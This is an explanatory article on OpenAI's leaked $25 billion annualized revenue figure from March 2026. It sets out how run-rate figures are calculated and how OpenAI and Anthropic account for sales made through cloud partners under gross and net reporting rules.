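# OpenAI's $25 billion in annualized revenue, reported in March 2026

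## What was reported in March 2026 and what a reader needs to know first

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, is private and does not publish quarterly accounts. Outsiders learn about its sales from leaks and occasional statements by executives. On 4 March 2026, The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology business, reported from one such leak that OpenAI's annualized revenue had topped $25 billion in February, up 17% from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025.

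Annualized revenue, or run rate, is a company's sales from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. OpenAI was taking in a little over $2 billion a month, which would come to $25 billion over twelve months. It had not earned that much over the past twelve months or in any calendar year.

Sri Muppidi, who wrote the story, attributed the $25 billion to one unnamed person familiar with the figure. That person and a second one supplied the $21.4 billion from which the growth is measured. The story also put Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival, at just over $19 billion.

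An increase in annualized revenue from $21.4 billion to $25 billion is growth of 16.8%, which rounds to 17%. The true growth was presumably slightly higher, since revenue had "topped" $25 billion. This growth took place over two months, January and February, so 17% is not a yearly rate. Monthly revenue rose from about $1.78 billion to about $2.08 billion, an increase of $300 million, or roughly 8% growth in each of the two months. The 17% is calculated from the two annualized figures, so it isn't independent evidence for them and would be wrong if the $25 billion were wrong.

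Most people learned of the story through Reuters. In the copy that ran in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Reuters wrote that it could not verify the report and that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The version from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*, has nearly the same text but lacks both of those statements. Every copy traces back to the same person, so the number of outlets that carried the figure is not evidence that it is right.

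Reuters credited The Information with the revenue numbers and the percentage, and added background that was not part of the leak. It reported that OpenAI had teamed up with four large consulting firms to sell to companies, faced competition from Anthropic and Google, aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on computing through 2030, and was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Reuters mentioned the consulting firms close to the 17% figure but did not claim that they were the reason for it.

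### How the two companies earn money

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), describes how the company makes money. OpenAI began with subscriptions for individuals, who pay monthly for a better version of ChatGPT than the free one. It then sold subscriptions to workplaces, where an employer typically pays per employee "seat", and added charges that rise with use. In what Friar calls its platform business, developers and companies connect their own software to OpenAI's models through an API (application programming interface) and pay by usage. The newest sources of income are advertising and commerce, which support the free version of ChatGPT. Both were very new when the March figure came out. In February, Fortune (2026) described the advertising as a recent test on certain users and credited OpenAI's momentum to subscriptions.

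Anthropic's revenue has much the same two main parts. A Reuters Breakingviews column, quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), divides it into sales to customers who pay by usage and sales of monthly subscriptions. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes more than half of revenue to enterprise customers and Claude Code combined. Claude Code is a programming tool that both individuals and companies pay for.

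How well an annualized figure predicts a year's revenue depends on the mix of subscriptions and API usage. A subscriber who paid in February will probably pay in March. API customers can double their usage or switch to a competitor within weeks, so multiplying their February bill by twelve could overstate or understate what they spend in a year.

Both companies also sell through cloud partners such as Microsoft and Amazon, which offer AI models to their own customers and keep a cut of the sales. If a customer pays a partner $100 to use a model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the partner's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The same payment can therefore add more to Anthropic's reported revenue than to OpenAI's.

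### Pace, revenue and "ARR"

Recognized revenue is what a company records as sales for a stated period, such as a quarter or a year, under accounting rules. In the United States, those rules are the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), which tie revenue to the delivery of the service. A customer who pays $240 in January for a year's subscription adds $20 to recognized revenue each month for twelve months. Auditors check recognized revenue. No accounting rule defines annualized revenue, so a company can choose the period it is based on and what to include.

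OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was $21.4 billion, 64% higher than the $13.07 billion in revenue it recognized that year. Tolomia (2026) reported the recognized figure for Quartz in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. In June 2026, the blogger Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and published the main numbers on Where's Your Ed At in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified the documents.

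Both numbers can be correct, because OpenAI grew so much during the year. Its revenue was about $500 million a month at the start of 2025 and $1 billion a month by July, according to an earlier report in The Information. The December pace of $21.4 billion a year is $1.78 billion a month. If revenue grew in a straight line between those three points, the total for the year would be about $12.6 billion, within 4% of the audited figure. This estimate is rough, but it is reassuring that the leaked monthly numbers fit the audited annual one, since they come from different sources. RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* says monthly revenue reportedly reached nearly $2 billion by the end of the year, which is also in line with the $21.4 billion pace.

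The faster a company grows, the wider the gap between its annualized revenue and its actual revenue for the year. If sales were flat, the two figures would be the same. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $8 billion higher than its revenue for the year. The usual wording makes the two easy to confuse. Reuters wrote in March that OpenAI had gone from almost nothing to "more than US$20 billion in annualized revenue in 2025", which a reader could easily take to mean that the company brought in $20 billion that year. Neither figure measures profit, and OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025.

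A third term, ARR, stands for annual recurring revenue. Strictly, it means the yearly value of the subscriptions or contracts active on a given day, which makes it a stronger claim than a run rate because customers have already committed to the money. Hardly anyone in this story uses it strictly. The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $10 Billion in annual revenue* spells out the term in full but, citing a company spokesperson, says OpenAI calculated the figure by multiplying its current monthly revenue by twelve. The total included API sales, which customers pay for as they go. Friar's January post uses "ARR" without defining it. In news about OpenAI, it is safest to assume the term means only annualized revenue.

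The March figure was the latest in a series of estimates of OpenAI's annualized revenue. The most reliable earlier figure came from OpenAI itself, which said in June 2025 that its annualized revenue was $10 billion, up from about $5.5 billion in December 2024. A spokesperson said the $10 billion excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025). The other earlier figures came from unnamed people, starting with a report in The Information at the end of 2023.

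| Date | Annualized revenue | Who supplied the number |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1.6 billion | Two unnamed people (The Information) |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | OpenAI (Daily Sabah) |
| July 2025 | $12 billion | One unnamed person who had spoken to OpenAI executives (The Information) |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | Two unnamed people (The Information) |
| February 2026 | More than $25 billion | One of the same two people (The Information) |

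Friar's own figures are coarser, at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. The first two are somewhat higher than reporters' figures for the same dates. Rounding might explain the difference, or Friar may have counted income that the other figures exclude, but the post doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

### How much weight the leak can bear

The $21.4 billion figure is well supported. Two people gave it to The Information, the chief financial officer had publicly put the pace above $20 billion in January, and the monthly revenue reported from the leaked accounts implies a similar annual pace. The $25 billion figure had none of this support when it appeared. It came from one person, whose job and motives readers do not know, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and had good reason to want a large number reported.

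Still, the number is not surprising. OpenAI's annualized revenue more than doubled between June and December 2025, growing by an average of at least 11% a month. It then had to grow by only about 8% a month to go from $21.4 billion to $25 billion in two months. Someone who knew only the earlier figures and expected growth to slow a little would have guessed close to $25 billion for February.

Outright invention is probably not the main risk with a leak like this. The greater danger is that the number is genuine and measures something other than what readers suppose, and that happened to OpenAI's figures later in the same year. In September 2026 Axios, Reuters and other outlets reported that the company's annualized revenue was around $70 billion. In October it turned out to be about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced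 the larger number to information that investors had received. OpenAI had not made a sudden loss of $20 billion in sales. Someone had "grossed up" the total, counting sales through cloud partners the way Anthropic counts them, so that investors could compare the two companies directly. Reporters then passed the result on as though it followed OpenAI's usual method. Several newsrooms had the story, which did not help, because the number they were all reporting had the same flaw. (The correction came from unnamed people too. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, cites one person who spoke on condition of anonymity.)

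Leaked figures can also be accurate. In August 2026 Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gave Anthropic's first-quarter revenue as $4.73 billion and its second-quarter growth as more than 140%. Two months later Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public. The filing gave revenue of $4.731 billion for the first quarter and $11.555 billion for the second, a rise of 144%, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. But these figures were recognized revenue for quarters that had already closed, and a company has only one such figure for each quarter once it has settled its accounting. Several figures for annualized revenue may be in use at once, as they were at OpenAI in September.

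The best confirmation of the $25 billion figure would be a public S-1 from OpenAI. Anthropic's S-1 gave investors their first detailed look at that company's finances, including $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI has also submitted an S-1, but confidentially (PitchBook, 2026). Even a public version would probably not list February 2026 separately, since companies report by quarter, but it would allow an indirect test. A pace of $25 billion a year is $6.25 billion a quarter, so OpenAI's recognized revenue for the spring of 2026 should be at least that much if the leak was sound and growth continued. The next best confirmation would be a statement from OpenAI that defines the figure. A company spokesperson gave one for the $10 billion figure in 2025, but Reuters got no immediate answer when it asked about the $25 billion.

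Until then, it is reasonable to assume that OpenAI was probably selling a little over $2 billion a month in February 2026, by whatever method it was then using. The first thing to check is what that method was. The second is how it treated sales through cloud partners, because that choice alone accounted for most of the $20 billion error in September. The same choice is central to a dispute over whether Anthropic's figure is inflated. Once the definitions are settled, the $25 billion can be compared with the revenue OpenAI recorded later in the year, and then with Anthropic's growth. It makes sense to ask what drove the increase, how much the consulting firms and the push to sell to companies contributed, and what it means for the planned share sale only after those comparisons.

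## How each company calculates annualized revenue

On 24 March 2026, three weeks after the $25 billion story, Sri Muppidi explained how OpenAI and Anthropic calculate annualized revenue in The Information article *The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth*. OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13 to cover 52 weeks. Anthropic multiplies its last four weeks of API revenue by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly chatbot subscription revenue, which it bases on the number of subscriptions active on the day of the calculation.

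Parekh, in *AI*, quotes Muppidi's article at length, including its sourcing. Muppidi relied on one unnamed person for each company, both with direct knowledge of the finances. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* gives the same formulas but summarizes the same article. Anthropic's formula has slightly better support, because Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews described it the same way in a column that Willison quoted in May. Kwok also cited one unnamed person, who could be Muppidi's source.

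Multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13 suits customers who pay by usage, because they spend a little every day and four weeks of their spending is one thirteenth of a year's. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription makes twelve payments a year, so the right multiplier for a month of subscription revenue is 12.

Suppose a company earns $100 million from API usage in four weeks, while its subscribers, who each pay $20 a month, increase steadily from 800,000 to 1 million. OpenAI's formula would use the subscription revenue from the whole period, when the company averaged 900,000 subscribers. Anthropic's would use the 1 million subscribers it had on the last day.

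| Invented company | Anthropic's formula | OpenAI's formula |
|---|---|---|
| API usage | $100 million × 13 = $1,300 million | $100 million × 13 = $1,300 million |
| Subscriptions | $20 million × 12 = $240 million | $16.6 million × 13 = $216 million |
| Annualized revenue | $1,540 million | $1,516 million |

Anthropic's formula gives a total 1.6% higher, even with subscriptions growing extremely fast, by a quarter in four weeks. The gap would be wider at a company that relied more on subscriptions, but if all revenue came from subscriptions and they grew by 8% over the four weeks, the gap would only be about 4%. The choice of formula therefore barely distorts a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether each company counts cloud partner sales in full affects the comparison far more.

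### Twelve or thirteen

Two short summaries of the original 4 March story give a different multiplier for OpenAI. According to both Ben's Bites' *OpenAI hit $25B annualized revenue by February's end* and GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026), the company multiplies the last four weeks' revenue by 12. That would be odd, since twelve four-week periods come to only 48 weeks.

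Both outlets were condensing Muppidi's story, so if they both give 12 as the multiplier, Muppidi probably wrote 12. On 24 March Muppidi wrote 13 and explained that 13 four-week periods make a full year, which looks like a correction. The 12 may be left over from an older method. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*, by Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo, defined the company's figure as the prior month's revenue times 12, and OpenAI's spokesperson described the $10 billion of June 2025 the same way. "The last month" and "the last four weeks" are different periods in most months, but February 2026 had 28 days, so they could be the same period for the $25 billion figure.

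| If OpenAI multiplied by | Revenue in the four weeks | Pace over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | $1.92 billion | $25 billion |
| 12 | $2.08 billion | $27.1 billion |

OpenAI's public statements do not show how it calculates annualized revenue. Around the end of March, the company said it was bringing in $2 billion a month, as Martin Peers noted in The Information, but both $1.92 billion and $2.08 billion round to that figure.

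The multiplier is more likely 13 than 12. The later and more careful account gives 13, and a company about to court investors had little reason to understate its pace by 8% by using 12. Thirteen also fits the estimate of a little over $2 billion a month, because $1.92 billion in 28 days is equivalent to $2.08 billion in an average month.

Multiplying February's revenue by 13 overstates revenue from monthly subscriptions. A subscriber who pays $20 a month pays the full $20 in February even though the month is short, so multiplying by 13 gives $260 a year when that person will pay only $240. If all of OpenAI's revenue came from monthly subscriptions, $1.92 billion in February would mean $23.1 billion a year. If all of it came from usage and OpenAI had multiplied by 12 to reach $25 billion, the yearly pace would be $27.1 billion. The uncertainty about the formula therefore leaves a range of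 roughly $23 billion to $27 billion, with the reported figure near the middle.

The 17% growth rate is the same with either multiplier if OpenAI used four-week periods and applied the same multiplier at the end of December. If it used calendar months, the 17% could be too low. December is three days longer than February, so a business that charged only for usage would have needed 29% higher daily sales to raise its monthly total by 17%.

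### Unusual weeks

One unusual week can change a figure based on four weeks of sales by billions of dollars. GMT8 Press added in its summary of the March story that the figure would have been around $30 billion if OpenAI had annualized only its latest week, which was its peak. That implies sales of about $577 million in that week. If the four weeks together brought in $1.92 billion, the other three averaged $449 million, and sales in the last week were almost 30% higher than that average. Growth of 8% a month would have made them only about 4% higher.

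Steady growth can't explain a week that strong, but a batch of renewals or a burst of API usage might. OpenAI could have truthfully advertised a $30 billion pace by annualizing that week alone, but to its credit it used the full four weeks. The strong week still raised the annualized figure, which would have been about $23.3 billion if that week had been like the other three.

An unnamed AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent $500 million on Claude in a single month after failing to set usage limits for its employees. Willison (2026) pointed out that multiplying this by 12 adds $6 billion to annualized revenue. With the multiplier of 13 that Anthropic applies to usage, it would add $6.5 billion, or about 14% of the $47 billion pace the company announced that May. The account comes from one anonymous source, and the spending may not have fallen within the four weeks that Anthropic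 used. If it did, Anthropic's figure included a full year of spending at a rate that the client presumably cut as soon as the bill arrived.

The period can also include unusually low sales. OpenAI launched its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November 2026 with a billing error that undercharged most users for their usage, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote on 25 November that the company had fixed the error and that subscribers would now reach their limits 40% faster on one model and 25% faster on another. The error probably lowered November's sales somewhat, because people who reach their limits later have less need to buy extra credits.

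Outsiders can detect this kind of distortion only from the next few figures, not from a single leaked number such as the $25 billion in March. If a spike caused a jump in annualized revenue, later figures will partly reverse it, or growth will seem to stall for a month.

### Customers who spend less without leaving

An API customer can reduce its bill by sending fewer requests, and the company still counts it as a customer. This is a greater risk to an annualized figure when a few customers account for much of the spending. Anthropic expected API sales to make up about 86% of its 2025 revenue, and it had at least nine customers spending more than $100 million a year each, according to an earlier article in The Information that Parekh quotes. The questions for investors in Morningstar's interview about the company's finances include how much revenue comes from the largest customers and how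 much usage customers have committed to by contract, neither of which investors can learn from annualized revenue.

OpenAI had a mild form of this problem in the autumn. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders told The Wall Street Journal that customers had not increased their spending, which could stop growth even if OpenAI lost no customers. Spending per customer would be the figure to watch, but leaks seldom include it.

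### Fast growth

OpenAI's pace at the end of 2025 was 64% above its revenue for the year. Growth alone can produce a gap of that size. Suppose revenue grows by the same proportion g every month. December is then the best month, November's revenue is December's divided by (1 + g), October's is December's divided by (1 + g)², and so on back to January. Twelve times December's revenue exceeds the year's total by the following factor:

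12 ÷ [1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)² + … + 1/(1 + g)¹¹]

| Monthly growth | December's pace compared with the year's revenue |
|---|---|
| 0% | The same |
| 5% | 29% higher |
| 10% | 60% higher |
| 15% | 93% higher |
| 20% | 125% higher |

OpenAI's 64% gap corresponds to growth of a little over 10% a month. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its S-1 gives revenue of $4.585 billion for that year, according to Sacra. That 96% gap corresponds to growth of between 15% and 16% a month. Growth alone could explain both gaps, so neither is evidence of exaggeration.

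Critics sometimes compare annualized revenue with figures that measure something different. flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed*, for example, contrasts Anthropic's $19 billion pace with a March 2026 court filing in which the company put its total revenue to date at "exceeding $5 billion". The $19 billion is a current annual pace, while the $5 billion is a minimum for everything the company had ever earned. A large difference between them is unsurprising because Anthropic's sales were growing more than tenfold a year.

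Annualized revenue can also be lower than a company's revenue for the year. At the time of the March reports, OpenAI expected about $30 billion of revenue for all of 2026, more than its $25 billion annualized figure. A growing company's annualized revenue rises during the year, so a February figure will probably understate that year's revenue, while a December figure overstates it.

### Changes of definition

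OpenAI's reported annualized revenue jumped to nearly $70 billion in September 2026 because someone had counted partner sales differently. At the start of that month, Axios was using a figure of more than $40 billion. Mills (2026) then reported in *Scoop* that "annual recurring revenue" was nearing $70 billion and that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. That increase would have meant growth of up to 75% in under four weeks, at a company that had grown about 8% a month in the winter. Strong enterprise sales made the new figure sound plausible but could hardly explain the whole increase. When a company suddenly appears to grow several times faster than before, the new figure may include something the old one left out.

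A reader could not have known from the label "annual recurring revenue" that the total now included the cloud partners' share of sales.

### The description from December 2026

Landymore and Muppidi describe OpenAI's method differently. According to Landymore's article of 4 December, OpenAI takes its income from active subscriptions over a period such as a month or a quarter, then adds a projection of customers' usage over a full year, based on their recent usage. In March, Muppidi described OpenAI as multiplying all of its revenue by a single number.

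Landymore's version cannot be complete, because adding one month of subscription revenue to a year of usage revenue would not give an annual figure. OpenAI must scale up the subscription revenue too, but Landymore does not give the multiplier. If OpenAI multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12 and four weeks of usage by 13, its formula is almost exactly the same as Anthropic's. Landymore's version also leaves out advertising, which an OpenAI spokesman describes in the same article as "scaling rapidly". The total revenue in Muppidi's formula would have included it.

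This is probably a less precise description of much the same method. Axios, citing The Information, wrote in September that both companies annualized recent sales in roughly similar ways, and Landymore does not mention a change since then. OpenAI may have adopted Anthropic's two-part calculation during the autumn, when investors were asking for figures they could compare with Anthropic's, but this would have changed the total by a few percent at most.

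The word "projection" is more of a concern. Multiplying recent usage by 13 assumes that usage stays constant. If OpenAI's projection assumed that usage would keep growing, it would be a forecast and not properly comparable with the $25 billion. Landymore's phrase "based on recent usage data" suggests the simpler calculation but does not rule out a forecast.

### Critics and defenders of the measure

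Ed Zitron, who later published OpenAI's audited results, criticized annualized revenue at length in August 2025 in Where's Your Ed At (2025). Multiplying one month's revenue by 12 doesn't account for seasonal changes, which matter for a product that students may cancel over the summer, and usually doesn't account for customers who will leave. Some companies also move the start dates of contracts to improve the number. Zitron accepted that the measure is standard among private software companies and that nothing is inherently wrong with it, only with how people use and interpret it.

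Within days of each other, The Information put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $12 billion and The New York Times put it at $13 billion. Zitron also argued that the two figures could not both describe one month's revenue, and that OpenAI was probably counting everyone who was paying on a particular day and multiplying by 12. Muppidi's formulas don't support this for OpenAI, though Anthropic does something similar with its subscriptions. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI took in $1 billion in four weeks, which gives $12 billion when multiplied by 12 and $13 billion when multiplied by 13. That may be a coincidence, but it would explain both figures without any deception.

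Zitron calculated that OpenAI would finish 2025 with about $11.89 billion in revenue and around $18 billion in annualized revenue, and doubted it could reach even that. Both forecasts were too low, as the actual figures were $13.07 billion and $21.4 billion. In the podcast episode *Monologue*, he also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using annualized figures to hide that they were nowhere near their projections for the year. But OpenAI beat its 2025 projection of $12.7 billion and Anthropic beat its optimistic projection of $4 billion, so the annualized figures were not hiding a shortfall that year. The objections about seasonality and departing customers are still sound.

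Annualized figures were a good guide to revenue in 2025. In the middle of that year, The Information reasoned that, with OpenAI's pace just past $10 billion, its goal of $13 billion for the year looked "more than reasonable", and that Anthropic's optimistic projection was well within reach. Both judgments proved right. Muppidi argued in March 2026 that annualized sales can be questionable because they are usually much larger than actual revenue, but that they may be justified for companies whose revenue is rising this steeply. Last year's revenue quickly goes out of date at such a company. OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion would have badly understated its size at the end of 2025.

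Willison also argues that Anthropic's figures can be trusted because the company published them in fundraising announcements, where lying to investors would be securities fraud. This argument gives less support to the $25 billion, which came from an unnamed person. It also doesn't rule out figures that are misleading but not false, such as the $70 billion.

Peers complained in April that the two companies' habit of reporting monthly or annualized revenue was "getting old" and was not exactly what investors needed. Mills also expects public-market investors to prefer actual revenue. Recognized quarterly revenue is only slightly less current than an annualized figure based on four weeks of revenue, and accounting rules determine what it includes. The best argument for using annualized revenue is that a private company may offer nothing else, as was true of OpenAI in March 2026.

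## How each company counts sales made through cloud partners

When a business buys an AI model through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI has counted only its own share, at least for sales through Microsoft. This can make a fivefold difference to the revenue reported from a single sale, far more than the 8% difference between annualizing revenue by multiplying by 12 and by 13.

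A company can't simply pick whichever of the two methods it likes. US accounting rules contain a test, and the facts of each arrangement should determine which one applies. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which the technology research firm Futurum Group wrote before Anthropic's accounts were public, correctly describes both methods as permissible under those rules but makes the choice sound more optional than it is.

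### The accounting test

The test is part of ASC 606, the US standard on revenue from customers, and applies when another party helps provide what the customer buys. A company that provides the service itself is the principal. It reports gross, recording the customer's full payment as revenue and the other party's cut as an expense. A company that only arranges for someone else to provide the service is an agent. It reports net, so its revenue is just the part of the payment it keeps.

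Hotel bookings are a simpler case. Suppose a website sells a room for $300 and keeps $45. If it only passes the booking to the hotel, it is an agent and reports $45 of revenue. If it bought the room in advance for $255 and would have lost that money if nobody had booked, it is probably the principal and reports $300 of revenue and a $255 expense, which leaves the same $45.

The company first identifies what the customer is buying. Deloitte's *10.1 General Considerations*, from the accounting firm's guide to the standard, explains that companies must do this for each distinct service rather than for the contract as a whole. A company can therefore be the principal for one part of a contract and an agent for another.

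The company then has to decide whether it controls the service before the customer receives it. Control means being able to direct how the service is used and obtain substantially all of its remaining benefits, and to keep others from doing so. For access to an AI model, control depends in practice on who decides which customers get access and on what terms, and who stands to gain from the sale.

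This is harder to judge for an AI model than for a hotel room. A model produces its answer at the moment the customer asks for it, so nobody holds the answer beforehand in the way that a shop holds goods. For cases where control is hard to see, the standard includes three indicators, which RevenueHub, a reference site on revenue accounting, lists. A company is more likely to be the principal if:

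- it is primarily responsible for delivering the service as promised;
- it bears inventory risk, meaning that it loses money if it has acquired something that customers don't buy or that they return;
- it can set the price.

Deloitte stresses that the three indicators support the judgment about control and cannot override it. Meeting two of them therefore doesn't by itself make a company the principal. Jonathan Wiggins, an accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, warned companies at a 2021 conference against treating the indicators as a checklist.

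The test leaves room for judgment. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model could reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the arguments they made to the SEC. In the same article, Lucas Ward, who runs a financial verification company, called accounting "more of an art than a science." But OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts seem to differ a good deal, which probably explains more of the difference in how they count sales than judgment does.

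### OpenAI's sales through Microsoft

For three years Microsoft was the only cloud provider that sold OpenAI's models to other businesses, according to The Information. It sold them through its Azure OpenAI service. OpenAI treated Microsoft as the principal in these sales and recorded about 20 cents of each dollar customers spent, according to Futurum Group.

The test supports this treatment fairly well, because a customer of the Azure OpenAI service was buying a Microsoft product. Microsoft ran the models in its own data centers, published the prices, sent the bill and was responsible for the service when it failed. OpenAI built the models, but supplying even the most valuable component of a product doesn't make a company the principal in its sale, just as a chipmaker doesn't record the full price of every laptop that contains its chip.

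OpenAI may be better described as a licensor than as an agent. An agent brings a customer and a provider together, whereas OpenAI had licensed its technology to Microsoft and collected a percentage of the resulting sales. When OpenAI's spokesperson defined the $10 billion annualized figure in June 2025, they called money from Microsoft "licensing revenue", which fits this description. OpenAI's revenue is the same either way, because a licensor also records only the percentage it collects.

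That 2025 definition left out the payments from Microsoft, so it is unclear whether the $25 billion includes them. A $100 sale through Azure added $20 to annualized revenue if OpenAI had begun to count the payments by February 2026, and nothing if it hadn't. Sri Muppidi wrote in March that OpenAI annualizes its "total revenue", which suggests that the figure included the payments by then but doesn't confirm it. Either way, the $25 billion left out at least the 80% that Microsoft kept from Azure sales of OpenAI's models.

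### Anthropic's sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic sells its Claude models through the three largest cloud platforms and treats them as distributors. The fullest account of its reasoning comes from a confidential version of its IPO prospectus that Reuters obtained in September 2026. 龙 summarized the Reuters report in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic records the full value of contracts made through the cloud marketplaces because it considers itself responsible for setting the price and delivering the service, which are two of the three indicators.

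The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that day that the filing kept Anthropic's policy of booking cloud marketplace sales gross.

According to figures from Anthropic's public filing cited in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026), about 48% of the company's revenue between January and September 2026 came through cloud partners, yet no single customer accounted for more than 10%. If Anthropic counted the clouds as customers, at least one would exceed 10%, because even an equal split among three partners would give each of them 16%. Anthropic must therefore be counting the businesses that use Claude as its customers and treating the clouds as sales channels.

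Inventory risk is the weakest of the three indicators here because there is no stock of unsold answers. The nearest equivalent is computing capacity. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had made $54.6 billion of hosting and computing commitments that it could not cancel, according to 龙. As with the hotel room bought in advance, it must pay for that capacity even if customers don't use it. However, Anthropic also uses its computing capacity to train new models and serve direct customers, so the commitments are only weak evidence of who controls a particular sale on Amazon's platform.

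A direct contract between Anthropic and the customer is good evidence for Anthropic's position, and none of the three indicators concerns who collects the money. Still, the clouds bill many of the customers and collect their payments, and a customer who gets one monthly bill from Amazon may see Claude as an Amazon service. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay in collection could hurt its cash flow even where it has a contract with the customer.

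News stories, such as Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, often say that the clouds "resell" Claude. Strictly, a reseller buys a product and sells it at a price it chooses. That would probably make the cloud the principal and leave Anthropic with only the wholesale price as revenue. Anthropic says it sets the price itself and pays the cloud a fee, which is not reselling in the strict sense. A reader who took "resell" literally would conclude that Anthropic had broken accounting rules.

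OpenAI treated Microsoft as the principal for sales of OpenAI's models on Azure, while Anthropic treats Microsoft as a distributor for Claude on the same platform. The two treatments are consistent because the accounting test applies to each service separately and the two AI companies have different contracts with Microsoft.

The cloud companies' own accounts should mirror these choices. If Microsoft is the principal in a $100 sale of an OpenAI model, it records $100 of revenue. If Amazon is only a distributor in a $100 sale of Claude, it should record only its fee. If both companies in a sale see themselves as the principal, they each record the same $100 as revenue. This could happen because each company makes its own judgment with its own auditor, but the big cloud companies don't publish enough detail about AI sales for an outsider to check.

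The filing does not mean that regulators have approved Anthropic's method. According to its cover page, no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The SEC's letters to Anthropic about the draft, and the company's replies, will be a better guide to the SEC's view. Axios expects the replies to include the justification for gross reporting. The SEC normally publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect.

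### How much passes through the clouds

The cloud partners' share of Anthropic's revenue rose quickly and then leveled off. The percentages for 2023 and 2024 come from the confidential prospectus, and the later ones appear in the public version or in both. The dollar amounts for 2023 and 2024 are those years' percentages multiplied by the annual revenue that Rijo reports from the S-1.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through clouds | Sold through clouds |
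|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| January to September 2026 | About $33 billion | 48% | About $16 billion |

The last row is an estimate. Anthropic's S-1 gives third-quarter revenue only as a multiple of an earlier quarter's, and Cape Fear Advisors used that multiple to calculate a figure of about $16.9 billion. Adding the $16.3 billion from the first half brings the total for the first three quarters to $33.2 billion.

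Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees on the $2.16 billion in sales made through them in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar. If Anthropic had reported these sales net of the fees, its revenue for the year would have been $4.23 billion instead of $4.585 billion.

Gross reporting raises Anthropic's revenue much more than its growth rate. If the cloud providers also took 16% in 2024, revenue grew 11.9-fold in 2025 on a gross basis and 11.6-fold on a net basis. The rates differ slightly because the share of sales made through cloud providers was rising. That share has hardly risen since, so gross reporting can have added almost nothing to Anthropic's growth in 2026.

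### A $100 sale under both methods

Suppose that one customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon and another spends $100 on an OpenAI model through Azure, under the terms that applied in February 2026. The table assumes that OpenAI included Microsoft's payments in its revenue and that Amazon takes $16, the average for Anthropic's cloud sales in 2025. The fee in any particular contract may be higher or lower.

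| Sale | Method | Revenue | Partner's cut, as an expense | Left for the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through Amazon | Gross (Anthropic's method) | $100 | $16 | $84 |
| Claude through Amazon | Net | $84 | None | $84 |
| OpenAI model through Azure | Gross | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| OpenAI model through Azure | Net (OpenAI's method) | $20 | None | $20 |

Whether a company reports sales gross or net can greatly affect its revenue and profit margins but is unlikely to affect its net income, according to RevenueHub.

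The table also shows why using the same method for both companies does not make them fully comparable. If both report gross, each sale counts as $100, although Anthropic keeps more than four times as much as OpenAI. If both report net, Anthropic's sale counts as $84 and OpenAI's as $20, although the two customers spent the same amount. Gross figures are better for comparing how much customers spend on each company's models, and net figures are better for comparing how much of that money each company keeps.

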